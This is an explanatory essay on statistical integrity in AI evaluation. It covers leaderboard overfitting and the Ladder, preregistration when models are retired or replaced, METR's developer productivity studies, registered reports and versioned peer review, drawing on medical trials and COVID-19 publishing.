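Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, and a participant who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 sets of random guesses. The best set will score about 54% by luck. But the participant can do better by using all the scores. Whenever a set scores below 50%, the participant reverses every answer in it, so the average set now gets about 51.3% right. Taking the majority answer from the 100 sets then gives a score of about 60%. With *k* sets and *n* questions, the expected score is approximately

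$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 400 sets, the score reaches 69%. On new questions, it would fall back to 50%.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes limiting what participants learn from each submission. The leaderboard shows a new score, rounded, only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. In this example, suppose the margin is 2.5 points and the participant's best score is 50%. Only about one random submission in 17 will beat 52.5%. The next improvement must then beat 55%, and fewer than one random submission in a thousand will do so. The majority trick fails because the participant can no longer tell which of the other submissions were slightly better than chance.

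Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows no faster than

$$\left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

for *k* submissions and *n* questions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this limit by about 26%. Under Kaggle's method, which restricted how often people could submit and rounded their scores, the worst-case error grows with the square root of *k*, or tenfold over the same range.

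The Ladder hides real improvements smaller than the margin, and halving the guaranteed error takes about eight times as many test questions. Participants can also get around it by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts one person holds.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout in 2015. It works on a similar principle but handles a wider range of questions. The analyst explores one data set freely, and the host keeps a second one secret. If a model scores 82% on the open set and 81% on the secret one, the host returns 82%, which reveals almost nothing about the secret data. If the secret score is only 70%, the host returns that score with random noise added. Each noisy answer uses up part of a fixed budget, and the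 host needs new data once the budget runs out. Blum and Hardt note that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can accurately answer an unlimited number of such adaptive questions. The Ladder avoids this limit because it tracks only the best result so far.

These methods restrict scores, so they give little protection if a developer can see the test prompts. Arena shares conversation data from private tests with the developers. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

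### How often overfitting happens in practice

The attack on the yes-or-no test is a worst case, and ordinary competitions look much better. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions that compared scores on the reused public test with scores on fresh data from the same source and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Sculley and colleagues add that the public rankings were a very good guide to the rankings on private data, even with thousands of teams. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to submissions from a real Kaggle competition, its leaderboard was close to Kaggle's, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

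One likely reason, examined in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that models built for the same task tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand submissions offer far fewer than a thousand independent chances to get lucky. Correlation has the same effect on hidden selection. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) also cites theoretical work showing that reusing a test does less harm when each question has many possible answers, so the yes-or-no example is unusually easy to exploit.

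Overfitting isn't always negligible, however. The same 2025 study examined the automatic tuning of models' settings and found that over-tuning did some harm in about 40% of runs. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) simulated a participant who deliberately exploits the scores from a medical data challenge. With full disclosure of scores, overfitting was strong when the researchers had shuffled the outcomes so that there was nothing real to learn, but only moderate with the real outcomes.

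The Kaggle results may also be too reassuring for AI leaderboards because the incentives differ. Kaggle decides the winners on a private test at the end, so a team that overfits to the public leaderboard harms only itself. On Arena, developers compete for the public ranking itself. Meta's customised Llama 4 entry shows that at least one developer has optimised a model for such a ranking, though one case can't show how common this is.

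### Remedies and what they cost

Singh and colleagues' most urgent recommendation is to ban the withdrawal of scores, so that every tested variant stays on the public record. Readers could then see how many variants a winner was chosen from and correct its score accordingly. But developers would have to reveal weak early builds and perhaps their release plans. Some would probably move their tests to private panels of voters, where nobody else could count them. A platform could limit these disclosures by publishing the scores after the model's release, with the variants' names removed.

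Singh and colleagues also want a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. If the variants were equally good, cutting the number from 27 to three would reduce the average inflation from 2.0 standard errors to 0.85. But a developer could still try 27 variants in nine batches, so a limit per model launch, which they recommend elsewhere in the paper, would work better. A strict limit would also restrict honest development, since companies often have several candidates near the end of training and want to know which one people prefer.

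Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which sets out the platform's current rules, adopts neither measure. Developers may test multiple variants, "subject to our system's constraints", and Arena gives them the results privately. If a developer releases a model that it tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This rule is stricter than the one Arena proposed in 2025, which would have applied only when a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. A model can join the leaderboard shortly before its public release if the developer confirms in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. These rules address lucky scores and substituted models, but a developer that tests many variants still has more to choose from than a developer that tests one.

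A log of all submissions would help outsiders even without a limit on how many developers can make. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records changes in method and newly added models, but not private results. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask developers for the number of candidates and a record showing that the developers fixed the list before seeing any scores. An operator that has every candidate's results can measure the correlation between them instead of assuming it, which usually allows a smaller correction.

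Submission logs can miss attempts when the test is public. The Open LLM Leaderboard logged 10,019 submissions from 1,663 organisations, and 3.2% of the organisations had submitted at least 27 models. But anyone could run its benchmarks on their own computers and submit only their best model, so the true number of attempts may be much higher. A secret test or a fresh round of voting prevents this selection more reliably than a declaration does.

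The easiest remedy is to show the uncertainty the operator already knows about. Arena now gives each model a rank spread, the range of ranks compatible with all the models' confidence intervals. Suppose a model scores 1,060, with an interval from 1,050 to 1,070. If two models have intervals entirely above 1,070, its best possible rank is third. If seven models, including those two, have intervals that reach above 1,050, its worst possible rank is eighth. Showing this range would discourage readers from treating a one-place lead as meaningful, an inference Yang and Chen found to be unjustified in nearly every case they checked. But the intervals are valid only if the developer didn't choose the model for its score. If it was the best of 27 private variants, its true rank could be worse than any in the published range.

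## Preregistering studies of systems that may change

Researchers can select results much as developers can on a leaderboard. Preregistration limits this, but it is harder to do when a developer may withdraw or replace the model partway through the study. The team needs to write a rule for what it will do in that case before it knows which option would give the result it hopes for.

### Choices that can change the result

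Researchers make many choices in any study, but trying different ones with human volunteers takes time and money. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that a new attempt with a language model takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the human tendency to shift estimates towards a number just seen, in 2,430 combinations of model family, system prompt, question, outlier rule and other choices. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or strong anchoring in reverse.

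In a larger experiment, reported in *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They treated the result from human labels as the truth. When the human labels showed no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one in 94.4% of cases. When the human labels showed an effect, at least one combination missed it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%.

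Those figures describe what a determined cheat could do. An honest researcher who picked a reasonable combination at random would reach a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models tested, and half the time with small ones. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one, and errors were most likely when the true result was close to the significance threshold. Newer models may do better, but Baumann and colleagues found that even highly accurate models could lead to wrong conclusions.

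Two further experiments help show what each choice can do. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) used two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots existed, so the right answer was presumably always no. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories, which was the second day about half the time. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) varied the design of AI judges.

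| Choice | Example of its effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Model | With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 13% of the reviews AI-written and Gemini 3.1 Pro called none | Thomas and colleagues |
| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged no reviews when it saw one at a time, and 13% when it saw ten at a time | Thomas and colleagues |
| Sampling settings | Grok 4.20 flagged no reviews with the basic setup and 6% with a high temperature | Thomas and colleagues |
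| Judge model | Leniency differed by up to 56.1 percentage points between judges | Vaugrante and Hagendorff |
| Exclusions | Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the second day in 62.9% of its usable answers in one setup | Thomas and colleagues |

The last figure is 39 of 62 usable answers, so 38 of the 100 were missing. Depending on how the model would have answered those, the share could have been from 39% to 77%. A team that can decide afterwards whether to drop, retry or count such answers can change the conclusion without altering the data it keeps. The choice of judge can also affect the result. The judges' average accuracy was 96.5%, so a team could pick a generous judge and still truthfully report that it was accurate.

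A team also chooses when to run its study. If it uses a floating label and dislikes its May result, it can run the study again in June.

Vaccaro's preregistration template covers these choices. Researchers give the exact model identifier, the full wording of every prompt, the sampling settings, the limit on retries, and the rule for refused or garbled answers. If an AI model scores the answers, they name it and give its prompt. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, because a team could explore freely and register a study only after finding a combination that works.

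Some economists argue that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to require it, since nothing else discourages researchers from trying many versions. Sharing the code can't replace preregistration, because it lets others repeat the final version without showing them the abandoned ones. But disclosing earlier attempts still depends on the researchers' honesty.

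### Three ways to register the model

A plan can fix one snapshot, fix a rule for choosing the model, or fix a way of working and let the model change.

| What the plan fixes | Question it answers | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| A snapshot | How does this build perform? | Relevance once people use something newer |
| A selection rule | How does the newest suitable model perform on a given date? | The chance to test the model beforehand |
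| A workflow | Does working this way help, with whatever tools are current? | Knowledge of which model caused the effect |

Fixing a snapshot gives the clearest result and is the natural choice for an open-weight model, which the team can keep. For a commercial model, the plan also needs to say what happens if the developer retires it. The simplest rule is to stop recruiting at that point, analyse the data collected so far, and never complete the sample with a different model. The estimate will be less precise than planned, but stopping this way doesn't favour either result, because the developer chose the date without seeing the study's data.

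The second option suits questions about what current AI can do. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggested it for medical trials, and Thomas and colleagues propose a strict version. Researchers finish their prompts and analysis using existing models, register both with a description of eligible future models, and run the study on the first eligible model released afterwards. This prevents them from tuning their prompts to the model they study. The description has to be exact enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues' description covered mid-tier conversational models from four named companies, available through one marketplace, and excluded small and special-purpose versions. They registered on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later.

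To test the idea, they checked how often a setup that gave a false result on one model did so again on the next. The false result disappeared in 17 of 23 cases (74%) with the peer reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) with the food diaries.

For the food-diary figure, the team counted a false result whenever a model picked the second day at least 53% of the time. With 100 pairs, a model that guessed at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time, and on a fresh attempt it would fall short 69% of the time. Luck alone could therefore explain most of the cases where a false result disappeared on the next model. The figure is still useful, because it means the next model gives the researcher a new draw instead of a second use of an old one. Only two food-diary results reached the 59% that an ordinary significance test would require, and neither recurred on the next model.

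Biases that several models share are harder to stop. Showing the reviews ten at a time gave false results on three releases in a row (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). A new model can also make its own errors. Grok 4.20 gave false results in four setups that had been fine on the model before it. Waiting for the next model protects against tuning, but researchers still have to check its answers against known cases.

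Thomas and colleagues calculated a median wait of only 10.3 days from a random date to the next eligible release. A bigger risk is that the new model won't work with the registered prompts. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, gave too few valid answers to be usable in any of the food-diary setups. The researchers' plan allowed for this by moving to the next model when more than half of the answers were invalid. A study with human participants can't start whenever a company releases a model, so its plan could instead specify the newest eligible model on the day recruitment opens.

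The third option treats the model as a replaceable part. A hospital that wants to know whether doctors should draft letters with an AI assistant may not care which model the assistant uses, because it expects the supplier to keep upgrading it. But pooling results across models could hide differences between them, for example if the first model slowed the doctors down and its successor sped them up.

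### The METR developer study

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used the workflow approach in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) to measure whether AI speeds up programmers. It recruited 16 developers, who together listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

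Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Because the design didn't name a model, METR could run it again as the tools improved. It began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first, and more than 800 tasks.

This time, AI tools changed how developers took part. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported that more developers were refusing to join because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more of them to refuse. According to METR (2026), 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. Others ran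 several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

Holding back tasks that AI would speed up makes AI look less useful than it is. If a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the rest, the true saving is 20%. If the developer withholds two of those four, the measured saving on the remaining eight is 12.5%.

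The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger but calls its data very weak evidence of the size. The pay, the tasks and developers' willingness to take part had also changed, so the shift from 19% slower to 18% faster can't be attributed to better models alone.

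METR explained its change of design after seeing these results, so the change can't fix the second study, but it can improve later ones. It listed six alternatives and some of their drawbacks. For example, randomising developers instead of tasks would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join if they risked having no AI at all.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of another alternative. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This design doesn't ask anyone to give up AI, and participants can't hold back tasks. But it compares a newer model with an older one on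 a single task, so it can't replace the original comparison between AI and no AI.

### Registered reports in AI research

METR found the flaws in its second study after collecting the data. In a registered report, reviewers look for such flaws before the researchers collect data, by assessing the question, methods and planned analysis. If the journal accepts the plan at this first stage, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. At the second stage, reviewers check that they did. An ordinary preregistration doesn't involve reviewers or a promise to publish.

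Registered reports are rare in AI. Gundersen (2021), in *The Case Against Registered Reports*, found that none of the top 20 AI journals offered them. Despite the title, Gundersen concludes that there is no good case against registered reports and that journals should support them. Gundersen does say that they don't suit some kinds of AI research. They add nothing to theoretical work or to exploration that doesn't yet have a hypothesis. The extra review delays the experiment, which matters when rivals may publish the same idea first. Most AI conferences also have one deadline and one round of review, so a team with an approved plan might not finish in time.

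Other researchers think early review can save resources. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) notes that feedback on a plan is especially valuable when the experiment needs expensive computing. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) says that reviewers may correct a design before the team spends money and energy on it. The promise of publication also removes much of the reward for p-hacking.

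Models can still change during the review. A three-month review of a plan that names a snapshot may use up a third or more of the time before a successor arrives. Reviewers could avoid this by approving a rule for selecting the model instead. The team would then pick the model after acceptance, so a slow review would delay the study without making its model any older.

A few AI venues have tried the format. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) explains that these workshops accepted papers before the experiments took place, which made them registered reports, and that registered reports are harder to run than preregistration because organisers have to find qualified reviewers. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, describe the workshops as small, with few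 submissions compared with the main conference. The journal *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems* also allows preregistration, according to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023). These efforts show that AI venues can review plans, but they are too small to show whether this makes findings more reliable.

Vaccaro cites research from other fields in which preregistered studies reported smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Less p-hacking would produce this pattern, but researchers who volunteer to preregister may also be more careful to begin with.

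### How to change a plan honestly

A preregistered plan can include rules for changing the study. In Vaccaro's example, the researchers run a pilot test, then give the model more context if accuracy is below 20% or switch to a reserve set of harder questions if it is above 90%. Following such a rule isn't a deviation, because the team wrote it before seeing the pilot data.

If a change comes up that nobody foresaw, the team should write an amendment before looking at any results from the new method. The amendment should include the date, the reason for it, and which results the team had already seen. The team should leave the original plan in place for readers to compare, still run the original analysis wherever possible, and report both analyses if they disagree.

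Several AI papers from 2026 follow parts of this practice. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reprints its four protocols in full with their dated amendments. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) reproduces a time-stamped plan unchanged, including three statements that later events had made outdated.

*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) used a much stricter rule. For one study, the plan allowed a single change of graphics card and driver before the replication began, and any later change would stop the work. Any recorded deviation would make every claim "descriptive only". One occurred, so the paper gives no verdict on that study's hypotheses. Such a rule prevents arguments about whether a deviation was harmless, but it also gives a less scrupulous team a reason not to record small ones. A milder penalty for changes made before any results exist may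 work better.

Publishing full data lets readers judge how a deviation from the preregistration affected the results. The test by Thomas and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a pilot model, although it had come out too late to be on the preregistered list. Seven setups gave false results on GPT-5.4, and six of them stopped doing so on Grok 4.20. The published results also cover GPT-5.3, the newest model on the list. Five setups gave false results on it, and none of those five did on Grok 4.20. The deviation therefore made the method look slightly worse.

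*Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of published AI evaluations, is a harder case because they replaced the model that took the measurements. Their plan named GPT-5.4 mini to screen the papers and extract the details, but they switched to DeepSeek V4 Flash, citing cost and coverage. DeepSeek cost about 7% as much per token. The paper discloses the switch and reports several checks on it. One check compared three models' answers about which AI system each of 150 papers had mainly tested. All three agreed 79.0% of the time when GPT-5.4 mini was one of them and 79.2% when DeepSeek replaced it.

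This is decent evidence that the new model was no worse at that task. But a team could switch models because of cost and coverage either before or after seeing its results, so it should state in the amendment which was the case. Similar agreement between models also doesn't guarantee the same headline figure. A stronger check would be to run the registered model on a random sample of about a thousand papers and calculate the main result with each model, which would cost far less than running the registered model on every paper.

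Two safeguards in the plan also didn't work as intended. The first required a halt if the three models agreed on an objective detail less than 80% of the time. Both trios fell just short, but the researchers did not enforce the halt. The second required a halt if agreement between two human coders was below 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers calculated 0.896 when they ran the check and continued, but the correct figure was 0.681. They also left out several registered analyses. They list all of this in the paper, which is more than most teams do, but they share the full register of smaller deviations only on request. Publishing it would have let readers see the dates.

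### Two precedents for planned change

In medicine, adaptive platform trials plan for change from the outset. Such a trial tests several treatments under one master protocol, with no fixed list of treatments and often no fixed end date. Patients are randomly assigned to one of the current treatments or to a shared control group. At set points, an independent committee reviews the data and can close a treatment group if the treatment is clearly working or failing. When a promising new treatment appears, the team adds a group for it without setting up a new trial.

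The UK's RECOVERY trial worked this way for patients in hospital with COVID-19. It began in March 2020 with several existing drugs. By June it had closed the hydroxychloroquine group for lack of benefit and shown that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen. It later added other treatments, including antibodies and aspirin. Dexamethasone became part of usual care, so control patients in the autumn received better treatment than those in the spring.

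That is why platform trials usually compare each treatment with control patients who joined at the same time. AI studies need the same precaution. For example, search engines might improve between January and September, so that the share of people who name the right condition using their usual sources rises from 34% to 42%. A chatbot that scored 42% in September would then look eight points better than those sources if it were compared with the January group, even though it was no better than the sources people had in September.

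A platform trial can treat each model as a separate treatment. Researchers add a group when a model is released and close it when the model is retired, while keeping the same scenarios, scoring and control condition. The trial has to be larger, because every new model needs its own participants and usually more controls.

The second precedent comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation before significantly changing a device, but the FDA can authorise specified changes in advance under a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote this power into law in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

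The manufacturer's plan has three parts: a description of each intended change, the method for developing and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would specify the training data, a separate test set and the lowest acceptable accuracy. If the retrained version passes, the company can release it and tell users what changed. Otherwise, the old version stays in use. A change outside the plan, such as detecting tumours as well, would need a new application.

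Researchers can borrow the idea of specifying a change and how it will be tested, but they rarely control the product they study. The stroke company decides when to retrain its software, whereas a team studying ChatGPT has to react to whatever OpenAI does. The team's plan therefore has to specify how it will respond to changes rather than what the changes will be.

A company that studies its own product is in a better position. In *AEGIX PULSE*, Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026) evaluated their firm's system for writing social media posts while it was still in development. They fixed the test data, the AI judge's prompt and the stopping rules, capped the number of changes to the system, and kept every failed attempt. They also barred themselves from tuning a later version to test data they had already seen and presenting the result as new evidence. They followed these rules even though neither of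 the two main improvements was statistically significant after correction and human reviewers didn't consistently agree with the AI judge.

### A protocol for a study that spans two releases

The following hypothetical plan combines a selection rule with the structure of a platform trial. A team wants to know whether a company's chatbot helps people decide what to do about medical symptoms, and the team expects the company to release two new models during the study.

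| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Eligible model | The company's newest general-purpose chat model with a dated snapshot, public for at least 14 days |
| Rounds | Three at most, with new participants each time. The first starts on 1 February 2027. Each later round starts when the previous one is full and a new eligible model exists |
| Groups | Round 1: usual sources, or model A. Round 2: usual sources, A or B. Round 3: usual sources, B or C. Each group has 360 people |
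| Fixed throughout | Ten scenarios, instructions, settings, and human scorers who don't know who used what |
| Entry check | 50 trial conversations. The model enters if at least 48 finish without a technical fault. Nobody scores the advice |
| Early retirement | Close that group and analyse the people who finished. Never substitute another model |
| End date | 31 January 2028, even if fewer than three rounds have taken place |
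| Amendments | A public log gives the date, the reason and the results seen so far. The team reports the original analysis too |

The main test in each round compares people using the newest model with people using their usual sources in the same round. With at most three such tests, the Bonferroni correction sets the significance level for each at 1.67%. If 44% of people choose the right action with their usual sources, roughly the level in the Oxford trial, a test with 360 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 56%. The team doesn't average the three models' results into a single figure for "AI".

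Keeping the previous model in rounds 2 and 3 takes 720 extra people, for a total of 2,880, but it lets the team compare each model directly with its successor, with a margin of error of about seven points. Without those groups, the team would have to compare each model's lead over usual sources across rounds, and the margin would be about ten points. The repeated groups also help the team check whether the snapshot has changed. If model A's lead over usual sources shrinks sharply between rounds 1 and 2, the team should look for a silent update before concluding that model B is an improvement.

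If models B and C both come out during round 1, the team skips B and tests C in round 2, because the rule is to test the newest eligible model. The team can't go back to B later, even if C does badly.

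## Peer review and journals when papers are updated in versions

A team that tests three successive models has new results after each one. It can publish them as three papers or as three versions of one paper. If it chooses versions, someone has to decide how much review the second and third need.

### Who checks a new version

Existing publishers answer this question in very different ways.

| Publisher | First version | Later versions |
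|---|---|---|
| arXiv, a preprint server | Volunteer moderators check scope and basic scholarly standards | Moderators can check these too |
| F1000Research, a journal | Staff do basic checks, then reviewers report after publication | The same reviewers may report again |
| eLife, a biology journal | Editors choose papers to review and publish the reviews with them | Authors decide whether to revise, and reviewers may update their comments |
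| Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) | Reviewers report before acceptance | The same reviewers discuss revisions before acceptance |
| ACL Rolling Review, for language-technology conferences | Reviewers report, then a conference decides | Authors can revise and enter another round |
| Living Reviews in Relativity, a physics journal | Reviewers report before publication | The check depends on the size of the update |

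arXiv moderators don't review papers or give authors feedback. Each replacement gets a new version number, and earlier versions stay readable, so anyone can see what the authors changed.

F1000Research, which began publishing in 2012, shows readers how much review a paper has had. A paper passes review when two reviewers approve it, or when one approves it and two more approve it with reservations. The paper's citation includes its version number and the reviewers' verdicts. A table beside the text shows which version each reviewer read, so readers can tell if, for example, both reviewers approved version 1 but neither has read version 3.

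eLife stopped accepting or rejecting papers after review in January 2023. It publishes the reviews with a short assessment that grades the importance of the findings and the strength of the evidence on fixed scales. The authors can answer the criticisms or leave the paper as it is, and they decide when to declare a version final. A paper with weak evidence can therefore stay in the journal, but with a label that says so.

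The two machine-learning venues use "rolling" in a narrower sense. TMLR has taken submissions at any time since 2022, gives reviewers of ordinary-length papers two weeks, and aims to decide in about two months. ACL Rolling Review started in 2021 and runs several rounds a year. Authors who get poor reviews can revise and resubmit in the next round, often to the same reviewers, instead of starting again elsewhere. Both systems shorten the wait for a first decision, but neither was designed for adding a new model to a paper after acceptance. A team with new results six months later would normally write another paper.

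Living Reviews in Relativity has handled updates in three ways since 1998. Authors could correct errors and make small additions with a public list of the changes. The subject editor alone checked short notices of new research. Major updates went to outside reviewers and got a new publication number. Some medical journals have instead published small updates separately from the article. During the pandemic, *Annals of Internal Medicine* published brief "update alerts" to living reviews, such as one on masks, with the findings of the latest search.

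### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have used rolling publication for a report on AI. The 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park led to the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which summarises the evidence on general-purpose AI for policymakers. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025. The writers had finished in early December, but later that month OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had done far better than earlier models on several hard reasoning tests. Bengio left the text unchanged and added a note about the results and what they might mean for the pace of progress.

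By the autumn a note was no longer enough, and updates were published as separate documents that left the January text intact. The first Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and said that AI was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". The second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards and risk management. According to a press release from the chair's office (International AI Safety Report, 2025), the first appeared on 15 October and the second on 25 November. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026 and drew on evidence published before December 2025.

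The full edition went through two stages of review. Outside specialists read early drafts of the parts in their field. A combined draft then went to a panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior advisers, and to representatives of companies and civil society. The 2026 edition lists 30 civil society organisations, 18 companies and about 70 individuals who commented informally.

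This differs from peer review at a journal because no independent editor can turn the report down. The writers consider the comments and use those they think appropriate, and the chair has final responsibility. Some of the companies that commented, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make the systems the report discusses. The rules for the first report, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), did let members of the country panel who still disagreed after seeing a near-final text have their view recorded in a footnote or appendix.

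The Key Updates seem to have had a lighter review. The first one lists the same kind of country panel and senior advisers, but only five other commenters, all of whom also commented on the 2026 edition. It lists no company or civil society reviewers. This is suggestive evidence at best, because acknowledgements may leave people out and a short document needs fewer specialists. Still, it fits the expectation that a faster version gets fewer readers before release.

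Readers also have to take care when comparing versions. In October 2025, the first Key Update reported that AI systems succeeded half the time on some coding tasks that take people more than two hours. Four months later, the full edition reported that AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. The later figure uses a stricter standard of success, but someone who read the two in order might think that AI had got worse. A line explaining the change of measure would have prevented this confusion.

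*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes that each working group of a United Nations scientific panel release its six-monthly and special reports as preliminary drafts as soon as it approves them. The reports would become final only after consultation with a wider committee of experts. Policymakers would get the evidence early and know from the label "preliminary" which checks were still to come.

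### Whether later versions get less scrutiny

Before acceptance, later versions of a paper usually get more scrutiny than earlier ones, because the paper starts as a preprint and is then reviewed by a journal. The danger comes after acceptance, when the authors keep adding results that reviewers no longer check but that appear under the journal's name.

Reviewing every version in full would take a great deal of reviewers' time. If a review takes about six hours and each version needs three reviewers, a paper with monthly updates would need 216 hours of reviewing a year, compared with 18 for an ordinary paper. If the journal instead reviews one version a year in full and an editor spends an hour on each of the other 11, the total falls to 29 hours. The physics journal's tiers achieve roughly this, and it is a manageable amount of work for a paper that many people rely on.

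The weak point is deciding which updates are small enough to skip outside review. A one-line change to the methods, saying that a newer model now grades the answers, could change every score in the paper if the new grader is more lenient. Adding results for a new model could reverse the main conclusion without any change to the methods. The length of a change is therefore a poor guide to its importance. A better rule would send an update to outside reviewers if it changes the scoring, the rule for choosing models, the analysis or the conclusion. An editor should decide whether it does, rather than the authors.

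Reviewers can do much of this work in advance. As with a registered report, they can approve the procedure for future rounds along with the first results. An editor then only needs to check that the team followed the procedure, which takes far less expertise than judging a new design. The three-round protocol in the previous section would suit this approach.

It is harder to see how reviewers could check a publication that changes constantly. In *Living publications* (Oettl, Mudford and colleagues, 2026), a group of mostly orthopaedic researchers imagines platforms where AI continuously adds new findings and uses them to answer readers' questions. They suggest that the research community could assess such a platform continuously rather than once, and they accept that this needs new guidelines for peer review. But two readers who ask the same question a week apart might get different answers,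 and a reviewer can approve only a fixed text. The platform would need to save a dated copy at intervals for anyone to review or cite. Oettl and colleagues argue for the idea but do not test it.

### What happened when journals sped up for COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic was a large natural test of fast publication. Horbach (2020) compared 669 articles in 14 medical journals and found that the time from submission to publication fell by 49% on average for COVID-19 papers, mostly because peer review was quicker. Papers on other subjects took as long as before, so the journals had prioritized the urgent work.

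The best-known failure was in *The Lancet*, which published a study of about 96,000 patients on 22 May 2020 that linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths. Three days later, the World Health Organization paused its own trial of the drug. Outside researchers who read the published paper soon noticed implausible figures, and Surgisphere, the company that supplied the data, would not let independent auditors examine the full records. *The Lancet* retracted the paper on 4 June, about two weeks after publishing it. Haste may have made the mistake more likely, but reviewers at slower journals rarely see raw data either.

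Preprints failed too, and one failure took longer to discover. A trial posted in November 2020 reported that the antiparasitic drug ivermectin greatly reduced deaths. The server withdrew it the following July, after a student found signs that the data were unreliable. By then other researchers had included it in meta-analyses, at least one of which had passed peer review. When the team behind that meta-analysis later excluded studies with signs of fraud, the apparent survival benefit disappeared.

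The dexamethasone result from the RECOVERY trial contrasts with these cases. The preprint of June 2020 gave death rates of 21.6% with the drug and 24.6% with usual care. In July, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a preliminary report with more complete follow-up, which raised the rates to 22.9% and 25.7%. The estimated reduction in the death rate, adjusted for age, was 17% in both versions, so doctors who acted on the preprint had relied on the right conclusion. The journal replaced its preliminary report with a final one in 2021.

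Broader comparisons are also fairly reassuring. Brierley and colleagues (2022) compared preprints with their journal versions and found that the conclusions in the abstract changed in 17.2% of COVID-19 papers and 7.2% of others, though most of these changes didn't alter the main message. The sample left out preprints that journals had rejected or not yet published by the end of April 2020. In an earlier study of biomedical papers, Carneiro and colleagues (2020) found that journal articles reported only about five percentage points more of the recommended details than preprints did.

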